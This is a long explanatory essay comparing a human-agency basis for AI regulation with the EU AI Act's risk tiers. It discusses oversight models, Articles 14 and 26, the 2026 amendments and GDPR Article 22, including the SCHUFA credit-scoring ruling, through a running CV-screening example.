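# Human agency and meaningful human oversight as the basis for AI regulation, compared with risk tiers

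## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Most laws on artificial intelligence sort AI systems by how much harm they could do and put heavier duties on the riskier kinds. The EU AI Act is the best-known example. Supporters of a different approach, based on human agency, argue that people should keep informed, effective power over what AI systems do, and that legal duties should apply wherever that power is missing. The idea has roots in European policy papers, the debate about autonomous weapons and legal philosophy, and its supporters do not all define it the same way.

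Suppose an employer gets two thousand applications for one post. Software scores every CV, and everyone below a cut-off receives a rejection email that night without a recruiter opening their CV. Under a risk-based law, the duties would depend on how dangerous this kind of system is. It would probably be in a high tier, because hiring tools affect people's livelihoods and can repeat one mistake across thousands of applicants. An agency-based law would instead impose duties because a manager chose the cut-off but nobody made a decision about the individual applicant.

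A system's risk tier does not determine whether a person makes the decisions. If a recruiter starts reading every rejected CV and overturns the bad scores, the software stays in its tier because it is still a hiring tool, but a person now decides. When a gym's booking program turns down requests to swap classes, no person decides, yet hardly anyone would call the program dangerous.

### Agency, oversight and whose power is at stake

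Human agency is a person's practical ability to make an informed choice and have it take effect. Either part can fail without the other. An applicant who never learns that software screened their CV cannot make an informed choice about contesting the result. A recruiter may see that a score is wrong but have no way to change it, so their informed choice has no effect.

Human oversight is narrower than human agency and consists of the arrangements by which people watch, correct, override or stop an AI system. It is one means of protecting agency, but an organisation can have many formal oversight procedures while nobody has any real power over the outcome.

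The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission, described three standard arrangements for human oversight in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision. The recruiter approves each rejection before it goes out.
- **Human on the loop:** a person monitors the system and can step in. The recruiter watches the rejection rates and suspends the tool when they look wrong.
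- **Human in command:** people decide whether, when and how to use the system at all. The employer considers CV-screening software and may turn it down.

The expert group thought that human intervention in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. An employer who is fully "in command" may choose to have nobody in the loop. Whether that choice preserves human agency depends on whether one means the employer's agency or that of the people affected by the decisions.

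The overseer, here the recruiter, has agency if he or she can change the result. The applicant is the affected person, someone about whom others make a decision with the help of an AI system. He or she needs to know that the software was used, to get reasons for the decision, and to reach somebody who can reconsider it. The public's agency is collective and concerns whether a society wants software to screen job applicants at all, and who gets a say in that.

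A law can serve one of these groups and fail the others. Giving a recruiter full power to overturn scores does not help applicants who cannot find out that a score exists. A right of appeal does little if the person hearing the appeal repeats the score. British survey evidence suggests that people care about their own position as well as the overseer's. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports a 2024/25 survey in which 65% of adults said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human, and 61% if they could get information on how the decisions are made. On the collective side, UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* reports that half of respondents did not feel that current decisions about AI represented their views and values.

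### From "human-in-command" to a basis for regulation

An early official version of the proposal came from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body in which employers, workers and other civil-society groups comment on EU policy. On 31 May 2017, it adopted *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion written on its own initiative. Catelijne Muller, the Workers' Group member who drafted it, called for a "human-in-command approach" in which "machines remain machines" and people keep control of them at all times. In the press release of the same title, she explained that she meant more than technical control, and that people should also decide "if, when and how AI is used", including whether they want machines to do certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions.

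This claim is primarily about the public's agency and secondarily about the overseer's. Letting a recruiter override an AI system would not satisfy it, because someone has already decided whether to use the system before the recruiter is involved.

Muller's approach to human agency also took risk into account. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, she wanted the degree of risk to determine whether a human or a machine makes a decision. A person should decide when the risk is high, perhaps with a machine's help. Otherwise the machine could decide, as long as a human could explain the reasons for the decision. Anyone applying her approach would therefore need to rank risks first.

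The Committee continued to press the Commission in October 2018. According to Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI and interaction between human beings* (2018), it asked the Commission to define the relations between people and machines in detail in the forthcoming ethics guidelines, so that people would not become subordinate to machines. EESC (2019) repeated the human-in-command formula the following January, and the expert group published its guidelines in April. These voluntary guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, with "human agency and oversight" first, ahead of technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal well-being and accountability. The expert group described all seven as equally important, so agency's place at the top of the list did not make it the basis for the others.

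Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, call human agency the fundamental principle of "meaningful human control", the idea that a system should respond to human reasons and that people should be responsible for its behaviour. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, and by 2014 meaningful human control was a central theme of UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later developed a theory of the concept that ties control to moral responsibility.

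For Liu and Xu, agency consists of two powers. The first is setting a system's goals, such as diagnostic precision in medicine or impartiality in court rulings. The second is keeping final authority over crucial choices, which means that a human choice must shape the actual outcome. In their example, a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis. The system must let the doctor change it, and the revised diagnosis must then be the one that counts.

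Liu and Xu's chapter makes agency the foundation, but it distributes decision power by risk level, much as Muller did. They would let AI decide alone in low-risk routine work such as data entry. In moderate-risk work such as content moderation, AI may propose decisions under human supervision, and in high-risk work such as surgical robotics, it may only assist.

If the absence of a human decision were enough to trigger legal duties, they would apply to the gym's booking program and every spam filter as well as to the hiring tool. Some threshold has to screen out the trivial cases, and the obvious one is how much the decision matters to the person it affects, which already involves a judgement about harm. An agency-based law can limit this judgement by asking only whether a particular decision has serious effects, instead of ranking whole categories of technology in advance, but it cannot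 avoid the judgement entirely. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches is about whether the law, once a case passes the threshold, should look at the type of system or at the position of the people around it.

### Lucy's argument from the nature of law

In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, the legal philosopher William Lucy (2024) offers a reason to value agency that does not depend on how much harm a system does. His argument starts from the fact that lawmakers set standards, publish them and attach consequences to breaking them. This makes sense only if the people subject to a rule can understand it, deliberate about it and adjust their conduct. Lucy could order the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October each year, but they could not understand or follow the order. Several demands of the rule of law follow from the same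 assumption, because nobody can be guided by a rule that is secret, contradictory, retrospective or impossible to obey.

Lucy contrasts law with what another legal scholar, Roger Brownsword, calls technological management, which means designing products, places or processes so that the unwanted act cannot happen. To prevent speeding, a legal regulator sets a limit, announces a penalty and catches offenders, and drivers still choose whether to comply. A technological manager has cars built that cannot exceed the limit. Lucy grants that the second method may well save more lives, but it makes drivers' knowledge of the rule and their choice to follow it irrelevant.

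Lucy intentionally uses a minimal notion of agency, in which an agent is aware of the world, engages with it deliberately and has some control over how. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he takes autonomy to also involve stepping back from one's desires and deciding which of them to act on. A person who follows every impulse can still be an agent, because pursuing an impulse takes knowledge and planning.

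Software can have agency in this thin sense, which is awkward for anyone who wants to base AI law on it. Lucy accepts the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's view that a system which observes digital data and acts on the result has a kind of agency, even if it only computes a social security payment from a fixed decision tree. Handing decisions from people to software might then move agency without reducing the total. Lucy replies that human agency is worth more, because tools have value through being useful to somebody, while people (and quite possibly animals) have value that does not depend on their usefulness.

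Can anyone say that one legal order leaves people with less agency than another? Lucy thinks so in principle, and borrows a measure of freedom from the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter. Count the actions a person is free to perform, *F*, and the actions that other people prevent, *U*. Overall freedom is then the fraction

*F* / (*F* + *U*).

In Lucy's example, one person can walk down a street, take and drink a glass of orange juice from somebody else's premises, and walk away. A geofence, an automatic electronic boundary, stops a second person from taking the juice. If only these three actions count, the first person scores 3/3 and the second 2/3. Lucy concedes that scoring a real society this way would be very hard.

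The example also exposes a weakness. The lost action is taking someone else's juice, and it isn't obvious why anyone should regret losing the chance to break the law. Lucy answers that agency would have to be valuable in itself, even when people use it badly, and he admits that he has argued for this only in part. Readers who value choice mainly for its results will be less troubled by the car that cannot speed.

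Lucy's target is "regulation by artificial intelligence (AI), not regulation of AI", so others have to supply the argument for a rule about hiring software. Part of that argument is easy, because an applicant facing an automatic filter is in much the same position as the driver of the speed-limited car, with nobody to persuade and no way to ask for an exception. Lucy notes that people cannot use their capacity to contest a record unless the designers build in room to question it. The other part is harder, because the employer can still understand a ban on discrimination and obey it by testing its software, without anyone reading each CV. Lucy's premise thus supports keeping people answerable for automated decisions and keeping those decisions open to challenge, but it does not show that a person must approve every rejection.

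### The worry about uncontrolled application

Supporters of the agency approach are concerned with more than the very capable system resisting its operators that people often imagine when they talk about losing control of AI. They are also concerned with a more ordinary failure, which can be called uncontrolled application. An organisation uses a system that has real effects on people, and nobody who understands what is happening can change the result. This can happen even with simple software, such as a cut-off score and an automatic email.

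Responsibility for such decisions is hard to assign. In the hiring case, the manager blames the software, the vendor blames the manager's cut-off, and the recruiter never saw the file. Liu and Xu argue that there is a clear basis for assigning responsibility when people can show they exercised reasonable control at the critical stage, and that accountability breaks down when people give up control altogether.

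*Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, cites a government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. Among large firms, the figure was 10%. The ICO uses the term for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" instead. It infers that actual use is low because people remain involved in many systems.

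The ICO's own work on recruitment casts doubt on that inference. The regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* quotes its conclusion that many of those using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many had called their tools decision support, although in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. Thirty employers are too few to give a national rate, but the findings show that the 1% figure, which is based on businesses' own reports, could be a serious undercount.

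Supporters of the approach can also point to public concern. The ICO states in its assessment that 91% of UK adults are concerned about computers making important decisions without human input, but in the source survey that figure describes only the "digitally disengaged", people with very low digital engagement whom the researchers interviewed by telephone. The survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), was carried out for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July and August 2024. The 91% does not cover its main online sample of 4,947 adults. The digitally disengaged group numbered about 200 in each of the three earlier rounds.

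Between 88% and 93% of the same telephone group named each of the other listed risks, such as hacking and the sale of data, so the 91% figure doesn't show a particular fear of automated decisions. Online respondents were far less likely to pick the two risks for which DSIT gives figures for both groups: 57% against 92% for insecure or stolen data, and 32% against 89% for too little choice over data sharing. Differences in how the two groups answered may explain part of the gap, but the 91% still can't be applied to the whole country.

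A YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults offers better evidence about the general public, though on a slightly different point. In it, 72% said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf without their approval for each action. That is strong support for keeping a say over one's own affairs, but it does not show whether people would want a recruiter to approve every rejection if that made hiring slower or less consistent.

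No general AI statute appears to rest on human agency alone, though this conclusion does not come from a survey of every country's legislation. The EU AI Act requires human oversight, but as one of several duties for systems in its high-risk tier. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer because it applies to decisions that no person meaningfully takes, but it is a rule about personal data, not a general AI law. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as still mainly an academic concept that has no agreed definition and is too imprecise to use directly in legislation.

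## How risk-tier law works and where it puts human oversight

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, requires human oversight only for the systems it classifies as high-risk. Whether a recruiter must be able to overrule a piece of software therefore depends on whether the Act classifies it as high-risk, which is decided mainly by what the software is for.

According to Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, legal scholars first debated what the law should do when a machine replaces a human driver, doctor or judge. Regulators then turned to risk regulation, which tries to reduce harm across a whole society and generally assumes that people will keep using the technology. The AI Act follows this model. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and it covers harms to health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination.

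### The Act's categories

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, divide the Act's rules into five groups.

| Category | What belongs in it | Main consequence | Human oversight duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Listed practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring | A ban, with some exceptions | None |
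| High-risk systems (Article 6) | AI with a safety role in regulated products (Annex I) and listed uses (Annex III) | Risk management, data checks, documentation, logging, oversight | Articles 14 and 26 |
| Transparency cases (Article 50) | Chatbots and systems that generate synthetic content, among others | Disclosure or labelling | None |
| General-purpose models (Chapter V) | Models that can do many different tasks | Separate duties for the model's developer | None |
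| Everything else | Spam filters, most games, the gym's booking program | Voluntary codes of conduct | None |

A system can fall into more than one category. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk, and applicants must also be told that they are talking to a machine. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts only three risk levels (unacceptable, high and minimal), because legal scholars have argued that the transparency cases are not a separate level.

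The same technology can fall into different categories depending on its purpose. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, in which case the system is high-risk instead. Other bans cover certain kinds of manipulation and predictive policing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

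The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, since one model can end up in thousands of products. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The law requires a person to oversee what the model does in a particular case only if somebody builds it into a high-risk system.

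The Act has almost no binding rules for the remaining systems. An exception is Article 4 on AI literacy, which applies to every provider and every deployer (the organisation that uses a system). It originally required them to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Since the 2026 amendment, they need only take measures to support literacy and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

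### How a provider classifies a system

The provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, classifies the system before selling it or putting it into use. Regulators can check the classification later but do not approve it beforehand. In the hiring example, the company launching the CV-scoring software would classify it before launch.

The EU AI Act covers a product only if it is an AI system, which must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Software that has learned from past hires which CVs to favour clearly qualifies, but a handwritten rule that rejects everyone without a driving licence probably doesn't. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), some automated decision-making software falls outside the Act for this reason. Yet applicants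 rejected by the driving-licence rule get no more human consideration than those rejected by the AI.

The company then checks whether its AI is banned and whether either of two routes puts it in the high-risk tier. The Annex I route is for products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. It applies if the AI is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude features that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

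The Annex III route covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The Act lists particular uses within each area, and the list is exhaustive. Recruitment is on the list, so the CV software is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The Commission considers a tool high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses. Excluding ranking applicants in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes the tool for that use. Buyers can also take on a provider's duties. For example, an employer who repurposes a general writing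 assistant to rank CVs may legally become the provider of a high-risk system.

Having a human reviewer does not change an AI system's risk classification, since the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" in its draft guidance on Annex III.

### Exemptions for systems that barely touch the decision

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four conditions, and meeting any one is enough. The Commission's draft guidance gives examples of each.

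- **A narrow procedural task:** software sorts school applications by the grade applied for. It would lose the exemption if it ranked the applicants or marked documents as "useful" and "less useful", because that involves a value judgement.
- **Improving finished human work:** software flags errors or contradictions in a decision that an official has already written. It must not produce a materially different result.
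- **Detecting patterns in past decisions:** software notices that a teacher's grades depart from the usual pattern. A person must review the case properly before changing any grade.
- **A preparatory task:** software shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions. It must not recommend an outcome for the claimant.

None of these exemptions is available if the system profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Scoring a person's CV is therefore profiling. The rule also protects recruiters. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks whether hiring decisions depart from company policy. The tool might otherwise qualify for an exemption, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

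A system's relation to a human decision already helps to set the tier, because all four conditions concern how far its output can shape what a person decides. The Commission adds that there is no separate assessment of whether the system is dangerous. Gasiola and colleagues instead read the exemption as a concrete risk assessment, in which a low probability of harm can take a system out of the tier. On the Commission's reading, a provider seeking the exemption has to show that its software scarcely influences the decision, and showing that it rarely makes mistakes is not enough.

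This exemption still falls short of an agency-based trigger, because it depends on how small a part the machine is meant to play, which the provider decides before anyone uses the product. The Commission says a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A provider also cannot do so by splitting a scoring tool into several harmless-looking modules or linked AI agents, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system.

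A provider that uses an exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration duty but reduced the information providers must enter.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 (July 2026 version, from the European Commission's *Article 14* page) mainly places a duty on the provider. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The article treats oversight as one more way to reduce risk and does not make human agency a separate aim. Paragraph 3 accordingly ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider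 can build the oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a recruiter overseeing the CV software, this would mean the following.

- **Understand and monitor the system:** the recruiter knows what the software does badly, such as reading foreign qualifications, and can notice when the scores look wrong.
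- **Remain aware of automation bias:** the recruiter knows that people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
- **Interpret the output:** the recruiter knows whether a score of 62 is a probability, a percentile or something else.
- **Disregard or reverse the output:** the recruiter can invite a low-scoring applicant to interview, or decide not to use the software for a particular post.
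- **Stop the system:** the recruiter can halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar, before the rejection emails go out.

Article 14 does not oblige anybody to use these abilities. A product can fully comply with the article even if the recruiter using it could reverse any score but never looks at one. The item on automation bias requires particularly little, because someone can know about a bias and still give in to it.

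Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is the only place in Article 14 that requires people to check an individual result. But EU or national law can lift the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the fields where a false match can do the most damage.

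Article 26 requires a deployer, such as an employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the employer must tell those people that it is using the system. Otherwise the employer is free to organise its own resources, and the article sets no minimum time for each review. The employer could therefore give one well-trained recruiter with full authority all two thousand rejections to check in a four-hour afternoon, or about seven seconds each, although a regulator might object that she lacked the necessary support.

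Neither article defines effective oversight, sets a share of errors that overseers have to catch, or provides a test of whether they understand the system well enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points to the same gaps and predicts that testing for compliance will be complex. Regulators might borrow from the oversight requirements in data protection law, but research suggests that these are also hard to implement and test.

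### Late standards and postponed duties

Harmonised standards should eventually supply some of the missing detail. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a provider who follows them complies with the law. The standards are late, and EU legislators gave this delay and the slow creation of national authorities as main reasons for amending the Act in 2026.

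The European Commission's guidance is also behind schedule. Article 6 required guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. These guidelines are not binding and only help providers work out whether a system is high-risk. As of May, the Commission had not yet published its guidance on how to meet the high-risk requirements, which include human oversight. Some national authorities have issued their own guidance in the meantime, including Spain's AI agency, AESIA, which has published a guide to Article 14.

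The amendment moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 26 are among the postponed provisions, so as of December 2026 the EU's best-known rule on human oversight of AI does not yet bind anyone. The law firm Steptoe notes that the delay does not affect the original bans or the duties for general-purpose models, which already applied. Most transparency duties started on 2 August 2026.

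Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. The amendment applies this exemption to the whole type and model, so it also covers new copies of an old product. An employer could buy CV software in 2029 without either oversight article applying if the first copy went on sale in November 2027 and the design has not changed significantly since. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

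### Why lawmakers choose tiers

Companies can tell from the Act's lists, before launch, whether they have oversight duties. For example, a maker of CV software does and a maker of spam filters does not, in every member state. Orwat and colleagues add that sorting by risk saves resources by letting regulators concentrate on the systems that seem most dangerous, and that it avoids holding back innovation too much.

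Another argument for regulating AI in advance is that lawsuits deal badly with many of its harms. Kaminski compares these harms with pollution because they often spread across many people, are hard to trace to a cause and may consist of a risk of future injury. Orwat and colleagues make a similar criticism of data protection and anti-discrimination law, which help people only after they notice that something went wrong. Requiring providers to test their data beforehand protects applicants who never notice a problem.

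This argument also counts against relying too heavily on human overseers. If the software scores women two points lower on average, a recruiter who reads one CV at a time is unlikely to notice the gap, regardless of their authority. A statistical test on thousands of CVs could reveal it in minutes.

### Harmful uses that the lists miss

The digital rights group Access Now made an early version of the objection to lists in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published shortly before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It argued that dangerous systems placed in the low-risk category escape scrutiny, and that it is hard to know in advance which ones they will be. Its example was software that guesses a person's gender from their face, which systematically misclassifies trans and gender non-conforming people, though many consider it trivial. Access Now wanted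 every AI system, in every sector, to undergo a human rights impact assessment, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to develop or use it. It also called for bans on the worst uses.

The Act as adopted addresses part of this. It contains bans, and the Commission reviews the Annex III list every year. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as the uses already there. The gaps can look arbitrary. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. A bank's software for judging whether a person can repay a loan is high-risk. But if the bank assesses that person as backing for a loan to a company they own, the Commission's draft guidance puts the assessment outside the category, because the company is the main beneficiary.

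Lists can also be too broad. A tool that finds duplicate documents may fall under Annex III just because a border agency uses it, and its provider must then document why it should be exempt. This is partly because the categories came out of political negotiation. When the Commission proposed the Act, it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce.

Access Now's alternative also has drawbacks. It would require an impact assessment for every AI system, including the gym's booking program, and somebody would still have to decide how thorough each assessment should be. Access Now accepts that risk assessment could help decide what should follow once the rights assessment is complete. The disagreement is therefore partly about which assessment comes first and who has to prove what.

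### Can anyone measure a risk to rights?

The Act's definition of risk looks like a formula. Gasiola and colleagues write out its most straightforward version, in which *P*(*E*) is the probability of a harmful event *E* and *s*(*E*) is its severity:

Expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

The probability in a risk estimate depends on what counts as an event. Suppose the CV software wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand. Its provider can truthfully report a risk of 0.1% per decision. But with two thousand applicants, and if the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly rejects at least one is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. A provider that has never looked for errors could even report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking" and warn that it rewards companies for collecting little data.

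Severity is harder still, because an injury to dignity or free expression has no obvious unit. The Commission conceded in its impact assessment that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts do sometimes put a monetary value on them. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission itself to pay €400 for unlawfully transferring someone's personal data outside the EU. But it is hard to see how a regulator could use such an award to work out the value of a fair trial.

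Multiplying severity by probability can also make a terrible but very unlikely harm look like a small risk. Gasiola and colleagues therefore propose to look at severity first and to consider probability only for harms that are severe enough. This requires only a ranking of interferences with rights from mild to grave, not a unit of severity, and courts already make such rankings when they decide that one right outweighs another. Gasiola and colleagues argue that this approach also describes the Act better than the formula does. For example, the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions but does not depend on how often the technology causes harm.

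This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can measure harm to rights at all, but it is less convincing against Access Now's main complaint, that human rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". Gasiola and colleagues still weigh the harm against the system's purpose and the cost of regulating it, except that nothing can outweigh the core of a right. Access Now's claim is too strong as a description of EU law, since courts regularly balance data protection against the freedom to run a business. Access Now's more practical point is that the companies themselves would do the weighing and have an interest in playing down the risks. Gasiola and colleagues largely agree, concluding that providers and deployers may place their systems in too low a category if they can choose the method of measurement.

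Orwat and colleagues extend the worry to standards bodies. Deciding how much risk is acceptable, or which definition of fairness a system should satisfy, involves value judgements, and they doubt that these judgements have enough democratic legitimacy when technical committees or companies make them. The same concern applies to the unfinished standards on human oversight, because whoever writes them will in effect decide how much control is enough.

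Kaminski's objection would remain even if the measurements were perfect. She argues that risk regulation is poorly suited to harms to autonomy and dignity, and that it encourages lawmakers to improve a technology without considering whether anyone should use it. CV software could be accurate, unbiased and well documented, and a rejected applicant would still have no person to persuade. Kaminski would keep risk regulation but add elements of precaution and liability. Like Muller, she also thinks regulators should ask more systematically whether a system is appropriate at all.

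## Rules that apply when no person decides

Decades before the AI Act, European lawmakers wrote a rule for important decisions that a computer makes alone, which leave the people affected with nobody to persuade. The rule applies whatever the software is for and however reliable it is. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

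### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France passed its data protection law on 6 January 1978, four years after the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, called SAFARI, to link the files that public bodies kept on each citizen. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved judging someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and private companies could use a profile for such decisions, but not as the only basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

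The words "only basis" left a gap from the start, because an official who had a profile and one other document could give the profile as much weight as they liked.

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the weaker French rule to the other member states. Article 15 required each country to give people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision had legal or other significant effects and the processing evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. A company could still automate a decision about a contract if the person got what they had asked for, or if there were safeguards such as a chance to put their point of view. A national law could also authorise automated decisions if it included safeguards.

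The European Commission gave different reasons for this rule as the draft developed. In 1990 it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, which is a concern for the affected person's agency. In 1992 it warned that a machine's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The rule is poorly suited to this second concern because it stops applying once an official is involved. If officials tend to defer to the machine, the rule will miss many of the cases that worried the Commission.

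Courts and regulators seldom applied Article 15. The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. A company that breaches Article 22 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling counts as such processing. The right applies only when there is a decision, no human is involved in making it, and its effect is serious.

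The regulation does not define "decision". An emailed rejection is clearly one, but it is less clear whether a score that somebody else later uses counts. In joint guidance in 2018, the EU's national data protection regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would exclude any case in which a person clicks a button. They wrote that a company cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

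A decision has legal effects if it changes somebody's rights, for instance by cancelling a benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. Requiring such effects gives Article 22 the threshold that an agency-based law needs. It excludes the gym's booking program because missing a class is too trivial.

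Article 22 also covers software that the AI Act probably leaves out, such as the handwritten rule about driving licences. Applying that rule is automated processing of personal data, and it can determine whether someone gets or keeps a job.

### Exceptions and safeguards

A company may make a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

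An employer who automatically rejects most of two thousand applicants will probably rely on the contract exception. Consent is a poor alternative, because an applicant who fears losing the job cannot easily refuse. In their 2018 guidance, the regulators accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may find it impossible to draw up a shortlist without automatic sifting, but they also state that automation is not necessary if less intrusive means could effectively achieve the same goal. It is uncertain whether two thousand applications are enough to make automation necessary. Three recruiters could read them all in about a week and a half if each CV took five minutes.

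Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A company may use sensitive data, such as health records, for these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards are required in both cases.

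Other articles of the GDPR require the company to tell people about such decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in an Austrian case (C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

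For years, lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 was a right that people had to invoke or a ban that applied automatically. If it were only a right to object, an employer could freely use software to screen CVs until someone complained, and most applicants would not know that software had screened theirs. The Court settled the question in a case about credit scores.

### When a score is already the decision

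SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete the incorrect entries. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

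The data protection regulator for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges asked the EU Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

Under SCHUFA's argument, she could not have obtained an explanation from either company. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but denied making a decision. The lender had made a decision but could not have explained the logic because it did not know how the score worked. On that reading, a business could avoid most of Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another refuse the loan.

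On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court ruled that creating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly to include calculating a probability about someone's future payments. SCHUFA's calculation was profiling and fully automated. On the last condition, a serious effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that lenders refused a consumer loan in almost every case when the score was low. The Court also stated that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it.

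The judgment did not make credit scoring illegal. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scores and contained enough safeguards.

The ruling makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between companies. Suppose a vendor scores CVs and an employer rejects nearly everyone below 60. By the Court's reasoning, the vendor may have made an automated decision even if a recruiter formally signs the rejections, because the test is how the employer uses the score in practice.

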